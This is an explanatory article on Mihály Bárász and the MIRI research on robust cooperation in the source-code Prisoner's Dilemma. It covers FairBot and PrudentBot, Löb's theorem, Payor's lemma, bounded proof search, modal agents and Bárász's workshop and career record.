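# Mihály Bárász and Program Equilibrium via Provability Logic

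## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, and Bárász's part in the work

Mihály Bárász, a mathematician and former Google employee, co-wrote the game theory paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) with five others. The paper considers two computer programs that can read each other's code and play a game in which each would ordinarily do better by cheating. It shows that they can cooperate without being copies of one another, and without leaving themselves open to a cheat, if each looks for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. The work came out of a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI. Bárász had been coming to MIRI's workshops since the first one, in 2012.

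### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs to one player; the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Two players who both reason this way end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. Fear of retaliation might keep them cooperating if they were going to meet again, but the one-shot game has no next round.

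Some theorists have defended cooperation even here. Barasz and colleagues trace the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a later version by J. V. Howard. A player who knows that the opponent is equally rational and in the same position should expect the opponent to reach the same decision, much as two good students get the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each or 1 each, so both players should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Decision theorists dispute the step from "the opponent is like me" to "the opponent will do what I do", and nothing in the ordinary game justifies it.

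In the source-code Prisoner's Dilemma, each player writes and submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the programmers collect the payoffs. Ken Binmore imagined such an exchange in the 1980s, with Turing machines (idealised computers) as the players, though he still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

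In this version each player chooses a program, so the choice of program is itself a game. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The two simplest candidates are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects; both ignore their input. A pair of CooperateBots is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to DefectBot and go from 2 points to 3. A pair of DefectBots is one, because no program can score more than 1 against DefectBot. Swapping source code therefore leaves mutual defection as a possible outcome and can at most add a better one.

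Any better program also has to be safe. Bárász and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates, so it never receives the payoff of 0. DefectBot passes this test trivially, and CooperateBot fails it. It is harder to pass the test and still earn 2 points by cooperating with a willing partner.

### CliqueBot, and the trouble with copies

Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that achieves this, and Moshe Tennenholtz later rediscovered it. Bárász and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

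To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs its own full text, which it can produce with a programming trick called quining. The program holds a template with a gap in it and an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. Carrying out the instruction produces the whole program, including the quotation, so the program does not need to store a complete copy of itself.

CliqueBot earns 2 against its own copy. It defects against every other program and earns 1 or 3, so it is unexploitable. Tennenholtz pointed out that two CliqueBots also form a program equilibrium. If one player switches to any other program, even one that differs by a single character, the opposing CliqueBot defects and the player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation can therefore be stable in a one-shot game, even without goodwill between the programs.

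CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with programs identical to itself. Suppose two programmers independently write a CliqueBot, but one names a variable "opponent" and the other names it "input". The programs follow the same rule, but because their source code differs, they defect against each other and get 1 point each. Bárász and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". CliqueBot also defects against differently designed programs that would have cooperated with it.

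Adding a list of other programs that CliqueBot should accept helps a little. But the programmer has to choose those programs in advance and check that each would cooperate with the new version, since adding the list changes CliqueBot's text. CliqueBot would still defect against a trustworthy program that nobody thought to list, because it doesn't evaluate opponents' behaviour itself.

Program A could simulate its opponent, program B, by running it with A's own code as input, and then return whatever B returned. This works against CooperateBot or DefectBot. But if B has the same design, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online explainer on this kind of game, bars the players from running each other's code for this reason.

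Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge tried to avoid the regress by treating the two programs as a pair of equations to solve. Their method looks for "fixed points", combinations of moves that fit both programs' rules. If each program copies the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points, and the method does not determine which one occurs. When a copier meets a program that always does the opposite of its opponent, there is no fixed point. Barasz and colleagues object that a method with several answers in some cases and none in others is not an algorithm.

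### Proving things about programs

Another way to find out what a program will do is to reason about its code. A reader can see from CooperateBot's code that it cooperates, without running it. A program can reason this way too if the reasoning takes the form of proofs in a fixed formal system, because checking a formal proof is mechanical.

The system in the paper is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check any such list and can generate all possible proofs one after another, so if a statement has a proof, a long enough search will find it.

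PA can express only statements about numbers, but source code can be turned into a number by Gödel numbering, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. This method gives every character a numerical code and combines the codes into one large number from which the text can be recovered. (A computer file is similar, since it is stored as a long string of binary digits.) The claim "X cooperates when its input is the code of Y" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which PA can express. The agents in the paper are themselves formulas of arithmetic with one blank. Filling the blank with the opponent's number gives a statement, and the agent cooperates if the statement is true and defects if it is false. Barasz and colleagues prefer formulas to running programs because theorems about running programs require untidy bookkeeping about the lengths of proofs.

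Proofs are also strings of symbols, so they have numbers. "PA contains a proof of φ" is therefore a statement about numbers, which PA can express and reason about. Logicians write it □φ. If φ is the statement that Y cooperates with X, then □φ is the different statement that PA proves φ. FairBot, the paper's central agent, acts on a boxed statement like this one. It cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Vladimir Slepnev had worked out this idea before participants in MIRI's workshop took it up.

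### Bárász's record

Most of Bárász's published work is in algorithms and optimisation. The online bibliography entry *Mihály Bárász* lists six papers between 2005 and 2024, including a 2007 paper on breaking a security protocol and a 2012 design for sealed-bid auctions. In *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming* (2010), Bárász and Vempala proposed a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints that moves through the interior of the space of solutions, whereas the classical simplex method moves along its edges. Bárász's address on that paper is Google in Zurich.

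The connection with MIRI began with an eight-day workshop that started on 11 November 2012. MIRI lists four participants: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Bárász, both Google employees.

All four put their names to the resulting draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. It starts from Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate that holds of exactly its own true sentences, because such a language could also form a sentence that denies its own truth. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a language can nevertheless contain a function for the probabilities that a reasoning system assigns to the language's own sentences. The function cannot be exact, however. A sentence G that amounts to "G has a probability below 30 per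 cent" shows why. If G had a probability of 20 per cent, and the system assigned certainty to that fact, it would have to assign certainty to G as well. If G had a probability of 40 per cent, the system would likewise have to assign G a probability of zero. The draft avoids these contradictions by allowing a margin of error, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. G then gets a probability of exactly 30 per cent, and the system assigns certainty to the claim that this probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but not to any claim about which side of 30 it falls on. The proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute it.

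The cooperation paper dates from the next workshop, held in Berkeley from 3 to 24 April 2013. MIRI's web page *Research Workshops* gives the wrong participants for it, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. The page lists the same eight names, in the same order, for April and July 2013. Bárász, Christiano and LaVictoire are not among them, although the April entry credits the participants with the paper. In its announcement of March 2013, MIRI named twelve people for the first nine days, including all six of the paper's authors, and the original four, Bárász included, were to stay until the 24th. The announcement shows only who planned to come, but unlike the web page, it fits the paper's acknowledgments, in which Barasz and colleagues place the project at the April workshop and thank MIRI for its hospitality throughout.

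Bárász attended two more of these workshops, in Oxford from 23 to 29 November 2013 and in Berkeley from 3 to 11 May 2014. MIRI lists Google as his employer for both.

In August 2016 MIRI wrote that Bárász was "slated to join" its core research team. That October, in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), MIRI's Malo Bourgon said Bárász had signed on as a research fellow and would work mainly on the institute's more theoretical agenda. At the end of March 2017 MIRI announced two new research fellows, Herreshoff and Sam Eisenstat, and mentioned Bárász only as an attendee of the first workshop. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) refers to "other researchers in the pipeline" without naming them. By July the institute had four new full-time researchers, according to MIRI (2017), and Bárász was not one of them.

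MIRI's review of 2017 also does not name Bárász among that year's hires. This is only weak evidence that he had not joined, because the review introduces its list with the word "including" and leaves out Herreshoff, who was certainly hired. Still, a research fellow who had started work would probably have appeared in one of these sources. It is unknown whether Bárász ever joined.

He also gave the institute $51,623, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors* as updated in April 2026. He must have given nearly all of it before 2015, because the 2021 edition lists him as a past supporter, a category for donors who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Bárász seems to have made no public statement about the risks of AI. By July 2024 he was working on optimisation in Budapest. *Matroid Intersection under Minimum Rank Oracle* (Bárász, Bérczi and colleagues, 2024) gives his affiliation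 as the Egerváry Research Group at Eötvös Loránd University.

### Two versions of the paper

The version of the cooperation paper dated 23 January 2014, on the preprint server arXiv, lists its authors alphabetically: Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire, Yudkowsky. People often cite the paper as "Barasz et al.", without the accents, which makes Bárász look like the lead author. A second version, titled *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, went to a workshop at AAAI-14, the 2014 edition of a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, and lists Patrick LaVictoire first.

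Other evidence also points to LaVictoire as the main author. MIRI describes the paper as an improvement on earlier work by LaVictoire, and on the same page refers to the whole line of research as "LaVictoire et al." LaVictoire also presented the preprint on LessWrong, the web forum where several of the ideas had first appeared. That post, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, is the best evidence of what Bárász contributed, since it credits "Mihaly and Marcello" with a computer program that works out how two such agents will play against each other.

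## How FairBot cooperates by proof

Written out as a program, with X as the opponent, FairBot's rule is:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The condition mentions FairBot itself because only X's move against FairBot matters. FairBot obtains its own source code by quining, as CliqueBot does.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, that is, if everything PA proves is true. It cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent X cooperates with it. Soundness guarantees that X then does cooperate, so FairBot never gets 0. A sound PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it and both players get 1. PA has a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and both get 2, although FairBot could have got 3 by defecting.

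### The puzzle of two FairBots

The outcome is harder to predict when one FairBot plays another. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, because each program would be responding to the other's provable cooperation, but so does mutual defection. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026), an online essay, describes a "circle of suspicion" in which each player defects because it cannot rule out that the other will.

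Most computer scientists expect defection when they first see the puzzle. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe putting a version of it to about 100 graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted that the programs would find no proof and defect. They usually reasoned that proving that the first program cooperates seems to require proving that the second does, which requires a proof about the first, and so on without end.

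Two FairBots always cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that assert their own provability, and Löb showed that PA proves them. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a sentence, since it is true exactly when PA proves it.

### Löb's theorem

The symbol ⊢ stands for "PA proves". Löb's theorem is then:

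If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. So PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ itself. This is surprising because the statement seems to express only modest trust in PA, and one might expect PA to prove it for every φ. If it did, then by the theorem PA would prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

The proof avoids the regress by using a self-referential sentence, Ψ, which is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". If Ψ has a proof, PA can verify it, so PA also proves that Ψ is provable, and the two facts together give a proof of φ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so ⊢ □Ψ → □φ. Combining this with the theorem's assumption, □φ → φ, gives ⊢ □Ψ → φ. Since □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, PA proves Ψ. It therefore proves □Ψ as well, and φ follows.

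### The proof of cooperation

For exact copies, Löb's theorem settles the match in one step. CliqueBot can manage exact copies too, however, so Barasz and colleagues give a second proof for two separately written FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. (The symbol ∧ means "and".)

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
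|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | The two programs' rules |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Both parts of line 1 together |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B as φ |

The first FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates because PA proves B, and the second does the same because PA proves A. Line 1 uses only the programs' rules, so their variable names and programming languages don't matter.

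Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who switched to another program could get more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, and no program can do that.

### Why defection does not follow in the same way

A parallel argument for defection fails, as Barasz and colleagues pointed out when they announced the paper. It would need PA to prove "if it is provable that both programs defect, then both defect". Suppose PA proves that the second FairBot defects. The first FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that the second cooperates. If PA is consistent, a proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation. But an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the second FairBot cooperates, and the first would then cooperate. PA cannot rule out this case because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent).

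PA cannot prove that any particular statement is unprovable in PA, because that would prove PA's own consistency. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. The proof needs PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

The asymmetry arises because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues also studied an agent with the reverse rule, which they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other, because each defects if it can prove that the other does, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot, since it never defects against a cooperator and so looks more generous. Critch and colleagues suggest that, similarly, two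 organisations that cooperate only because neither can predict the other's betrayal might start defecting once they open their records to each other.

### Slepnev's result, and how far the programs may differ

Vladimir Slepnev posed the problem in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). Each of his two programs looks for a proof that both will make the same move, and cooperates if it finds one. The programs can use different proof systems and limits on proof length. Slepnev was formalising an idea of Yudkowsky's, roughly "I cooperate if I expect you to cooperate if and only if I do". Barasz and colleagues credit him with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, and reproduce it with his permission.

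In a later draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012), Slepnev described a class of programs that cooperate with each other. A member must never cooperate with a defector. There must also be a reasonably short proof that it will cooperate with any opponent if a somewhat longer proof shows that the two make the same move. Any two members form a program equilibrium. The class includes different implementations of the same algorithm, programs that search a little further, and programs with stronger axioms.

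Barasz and colleagues even allow the two programs' axioms to contradict each other. It is enough that both proof systems prove everything some common system proves, that Löb's theorem holds in the common system, and that the common system can establish these facts. One FairBot could use PA+1 and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both systems contain PA, so the proof of cooperation still works.

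The second FairBot would be a bad program to submit, though, because its extra axiom is false and its unexploitability depends on its proof system being sound. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects, since PA proves no such thing. But the false axiom implies that PA proves everything, so this FairBot would find a "proof" that its opponent cooperates, cooperate in return, and get 0.

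### Payor's shorter route

Löb's theorem gives the right answer, but the sentence Ψ has no obvious meaning for the players. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Andrew Critch used a lemma by James Payor to prove cooperation without it. Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is "trustworthy" if it cooperates whenever it can verify that it will (□x → x). The lemma assumes that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines, including the assumption.

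| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True by logic alone: a group that cooperates is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, with both sides provable |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3: the group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | PA has proved line 4, so line 4 is provable |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3: the group cooperates |

By Critch's count, a proof that starts by deriving Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. Payor's lemma also works in weaker logics. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, it holds in every normal modal logic, a much wider family than provability logic. However, it has to assume line 3 to derive line 4, while Löb's theorem assumes only line 4, which is weaker.

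For two players, Payor's condition is that a player cooperates exactly when it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, then my opponent cooperates". In symbols, this is A ↔ □(□A → B). *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains this in terms of betrayal, which means defecting against someone who provably cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. Such a player never betrays anyone, because an opponent that provably cooperates provably doesn't betray. Two fair players can each prove this about the other, so both cooperate.

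The condition uses an "if" statement, which counts as true when its first part is false. A player that could prove its own cooperation was unprovable would therefore have to cooperate, even with DefectBot. This never happens, because PA cannot prove that anything is unprovable.

Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's. If A satisfies Payor's condition, it cooperates exactly when PA proves "if A's cooperation is provable, then B". Suppose A cooperates. Then PA has a proof of this conditional, and because PA can verify any proof that exists, it also proves that A cooperates. PA likewise proves that A's cooperation is provable, and combining this with the conditional gives a proof of B. Conversely, a proof of B trivially gives a proof of the conditional, so A cooperates. A therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves B, which is FairBot's rule.

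None of this uses Löb's theorem, but the proof that every FairBot satisfies Payor's condition does. For a FairBot, A is the same as □B, so Payor's condition becomes □(□□B → B), and deriving □B from that requires Löb's theorem. *Is there only one FairBot* gives a more general version of the equivalence argument, based on the fact that conditions of this type have only one solution. It also shows that Slepnev's "same move" rule is equivalent to FairBot's.

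The equivalence was not obvious to people working on the problem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented a "Payorian FairBot" as a new agent that was simpler to reason about, and a July 2026 follow-up was titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". Payor had already conceded in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) that the core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem", though he later added that his constructions still seemed better founded, for reasons he couldn't yet explain. Payor's lemma gives a shorter and more intelligible proof, but the agent plays the same moves as before.

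A reply to *Is there only one FairBot* describes another agent of FairBot's kind, which cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates (□□B instead of □B). This agent is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with FairBot.

### FairBot on a finite computer

The FairBot described so far could not run as an ordinary program, because against DefectBot it would search for a proof forever and never return a move. A practical version needs a limit, k, on the length of the proof. It checks every string of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. This version is still unexploitable for every k, because it cooperates only when it finds such a proof.

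Mutual cooperation is less certain, because a proof can exist and still be too long to find. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. Two limited FairBots face a similar difficulty, because each step of the argument adds length and the proof has to fit within the same limit that it is about.

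Barasz and colleagues treated this as a technicality, writing that versions of Löb's theorem for limited proofs were well known to logicians and that all their theorems would carry over with suitable limits. Slepnev's 2012 draft relied on such a version, but when a reader asked for the proof, he said only that he would try. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected limited FairBots to cooperate, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and suspected the claim might be false.

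Critch (2016) then supplied the proof, and a journal version followed in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). The theorem concerns a series of statements p[k], one for each limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". It has two conditions:

- The proof system proves, for every k above some starting point, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true.
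- For large k, f(k) stays above some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k.

If both hold, there is a threshold such that the system proves p[k] for every k above it.

The condition involves a logarithm because writing down k takes about log k characters (one million has seven digits). A proof about a program with limit k has to mention k, so it must be at least that long. The logarithmic condition is enough if formally checking a proof takes at most some fixed multiple of its length, which Critch and colleagues assume. FairBot easily meets the condition because its f(k) is k. Two FairBots with the same limit therefore cooperate if the limit is large enough, but the theorem gives no figure for how large.

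Roughly, Critch's second theorem shows that a FairBot with a large enough limit also cooperates with any other program that always cooperates with agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. If a program would have cooperated but its code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, FairBot defects, so opponents benefit from being easy to understand as well as from cooperating.

Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length, which is one reason some researchers prefer agents that simulate their opponents. Critch and colleagues reply that Critch's theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But that proof depends on how the programs implement their rules, so programmers who want this speed have to give up some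 freedom in how they write the programs.

### Surprises and open problems with limited agents

The same paper extends the result to two other kinds of agent. The first cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". With large enough limits, two such agents cooperate with each other and with FairBot. The second kind acts at random, cooperating with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least one half and the limit is large enough, the probability that two of these agents both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.95, that is at least 0.9.

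Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems. One is what happens when a limited FairBot plays a limited CUPOD, and they conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. That is the outcome without limits. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that FairBot defects, and FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Either proof would show that the other program's search fails. PA never proves that a proof doesn't exist, so neither program finds one. This reasoning fails with limits, because PA can prove that a statement has no proof of up to k characters by checking every string up to that length. The open question is whether such a proof can be short enough for the other program to find.

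Other problems on the list are more practical. Critch and colleagues asked whether two limited FairBots could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer with existing proof software, and guessed that they could. They also proposed extending Bárász and Herreshoff's program to report how long a proof each agent needs, which would first require a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* sketches a version of Payor's lemma with short, medium and long proofs, but omits the detailed calculations. Critch and colleagues also did not know whether PrudentBot, which relies on a second proof search to avoid cooperating with CooperateBot, has a version that works with limited proofs.

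## Modal agents, PrudentBot and the program that computes their play

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it one point less than defecting would. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. Its play is harder to work out by hand because it searches for two proofs, one of them about how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues therefore define a class of agents for which a short calculation gives the outcome of every match without a proof search.

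### Agents defined by what PA can prove

Write X(Y) for the statement that X cooperates with Y. FairBot's rule is then FB(X) ↔ □X(FB). A modal agent is an agent with a rule of this general kind, written in provability logic (GL), the logic of the □ symbol. More exactly, X is a modal agent if there is a GL formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z:

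X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

The formula can use what the opponent does against X and against the agents on the list, and nothing else about the opponent. An agent with an empty list has rank 0. An agent has rank 1 if its list contains only rank-0 agents, and so on upwards, which rules out circular definitions where X consults Y and Y consults X. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it tests its opponent against DefectBot. (Rank is not the number of nested boxes, although Arbital runs the two together. The agent that cooperates when □□B holds has two nested boxes and rank 0.)

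Every mention of the opponent's moves in φ must be inside a box. Without the box, a rule such as X(Z) ↔ Z(X) copies the opponent's move, and a match can have several outcomes or none, as in the method of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge.

The boxes remove this problem, thanks to the fixed-point theorem of GL. Suppose a statement p must satisfy p ↔ φ(p), and every p in φ is inside a box. The theorem provides a formula ψ, not containing p, that solves the equation, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. According to *A primer on provability logic*, an introduction to the tools behind the cooperation paper, a computer program can calculate ψ from φ. Substituting one modal agent's rule into the other's produces an equation of this form, so the formulas of any two modal agents determine exactly one outcome.

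It also follows that modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents make the same move against every program, a modal agent makes the same move against both. CliqueBot defects against a reworded copy of itself, so it is not a modal agent.

### Working out a match world by world

Logicians evaluate modal formulas with "possible worlds", some of which are visible from others. Lyon and Taher (2026), in *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents*, give the standard definition for GL: □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world visible from it, and no chain of visible worlds goes on forever. A match between two modal agents leaves no free variables in the formulas, and in that case a single line of worlds is enough. Number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rule is then:

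□φ holds at world n if φ holds at every world lower than n.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. World 0 is therefore a world in which PA is inconsistent. The calculation includes it because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot rule it out. From world 1 upwards, □⊥ is false.

The program works out a match by filling in a table of both agents' moves, starting at world 0 and going up one world at a time. Whether a boxed statement is true at a world depends only on lower worlds, so each new entry follows from entries already in the table. A boxed statement can change only once, from true to false, because if the statement inside the box fails at one world, the boxed statement is false at all higher worlds. Once every boxed statement has the same truth value at two neighbouring worlds,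 nothing changes again. The move that persists is the agent's actual move, because PA is consistent, and so is each stronger system obtained by adding the consistency of the previous one as an axiom.

Here is the method applied to FairBot, where C means "cooperates" and D means "defects". The contrary agent in the last two rows cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so its rule is N(X) ↔ ¬□X(N), where ¬ means "not".

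| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against the contrary agent | C | D | D | D |
| The contrary agent against FairBot | D | D | C | C |

Two FairBots both cooperate at world 0, where every boxed statement is vacuously true. At world 1, each has cooperated at the only lower world, so both cooperate again, and the same holds at every higher world. This agrees with the proof by Löb's theorem. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at world 0 for the same reason, but it defects from world 1 onward because DefectBot defected at world 0.

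The contrary agent is the provability-based version of a program that always does the opposite of its opponent. Its match against FairBot has a definite outcome, in which the contrary agent cooperates, FairBot defects, and the contrary agent gets 0. Arbital's analysis of this match gets FairBot's move right but wrongly calls the contrary agent's formula false. The formula reduces to ¬□□⊥, which is true.

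A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* pictures the worlds as days, with everything true on the first day, so FairBot's rule becomes "I will cooperate today if you cooperated with me yesterday".

The tables also show how strong a proof system must be to prove each move. PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA proves the statements that hold at every world. The axiom of PA+1 excludes world 0, so PA+1 proves whatever holds from world 1 upwards, and PA+n proves whatever holds from world n upwards. This is why the proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot needs PA+1.

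### PrudentBot

PrudentBot's rule uses both PA and PA+1:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is. It uses the DefectBot test to identify opponents that would cooperate even with a program that always defects, and it defects against them.

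A proof of φ in PA+1 amounts to a proof in PA of "if PA is consistent, then φ". In GL the rule is therefore:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

At world n, PrudentBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower world and defects against DefectBot at every lower world except world 0. PrudentBot depends on this exception, which comes from PA+1. The last two rows of the table show a variant that uses plain PA for both proofs.

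| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PA-only variant against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PA-only variant against itself | C | D | D | D |

CooperateBot passes the DefectBot test at world 1, because the only lower world is world 0, which the test excludes. At world 2 the test covers world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects from world 2 on. Proving this defection requires PA+2.

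FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects from world 1 upwards, so it passes PrudentBot's test. That leaves only the first condition, and the match runs like one between two FairBots. PrudentBot plays the same way against DefectBot as FairBot does, so it passes its own test too.

The PA-only variant's test checks world 0 too. Like PrudentBot, the variant cooperates with DefectBot there, so it fails its own test at world 1 and every later world. Barasz and colleagues point out that such a variant cannot cooperate with itself. It also defects against every other modal agent. All boxed statements are true at world 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. It therefore cannot meet the variant's requirement to cooperate with the variant and defect against DefectBot at that world.

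PrudentBot would cooperate with more agents if it used a system stronger than PA+1 for the DefectBot test. For example, it defects against the □□B agent, because that agent plays C, C, D, D and so on against DefectBot and fails the test at world 1. With PA+2, the test would skip world 1 as well, and the two would cooperate. PrudentBot would remain as safe as before, because its safety depends on the other proof, that its opponent cooperates with it.

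Readers of the post where Barasz and colleagues announced the paper asked Patrick LaVictoire whether PrudentBots with different proof systems cooperate with each other. He first said yes, citing a formal check and the evaluator program, then corrected himself in the comments. He explained that the system each agent uses for the DefectBot test must be able to prove the consistency of the system the other uses to look for cooperation. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+1 therefore defects against one with PA+1 and PA+2, because the second agent cooperates with DefectBot up to world 1, one world too long to pass the first agent's test. LaVictoire said he would probably submit a version with PA for the first proof and PA+N, for some large N, for the second. With N = 100, this version cooperates with the original PrudentBot and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

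### Why the test needs a third program

Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank-0 agent can do what PrudentBot does, which justifies its seemingly inelegant reference to DefectBot, an agent that isn't playing. If PA proves that a rank-0 agent X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. Let φ be X's formula, and let ⊤ stand for a statement that is always true.

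| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤) | CooperateBot always cooperates |
| 2 | X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)) | FairBot's move against X is □X(FB) |
| 3 | X(FB) | Assumption |
| 4 | □X(FB) | PA has proved line 3, so line 3 is provable |
| 5 | X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤) | Line 4 makes □X(FB) equivalent to ⊤ in line 2 |
| 6 | X(CB) | Lines 3, 5 and 1 |

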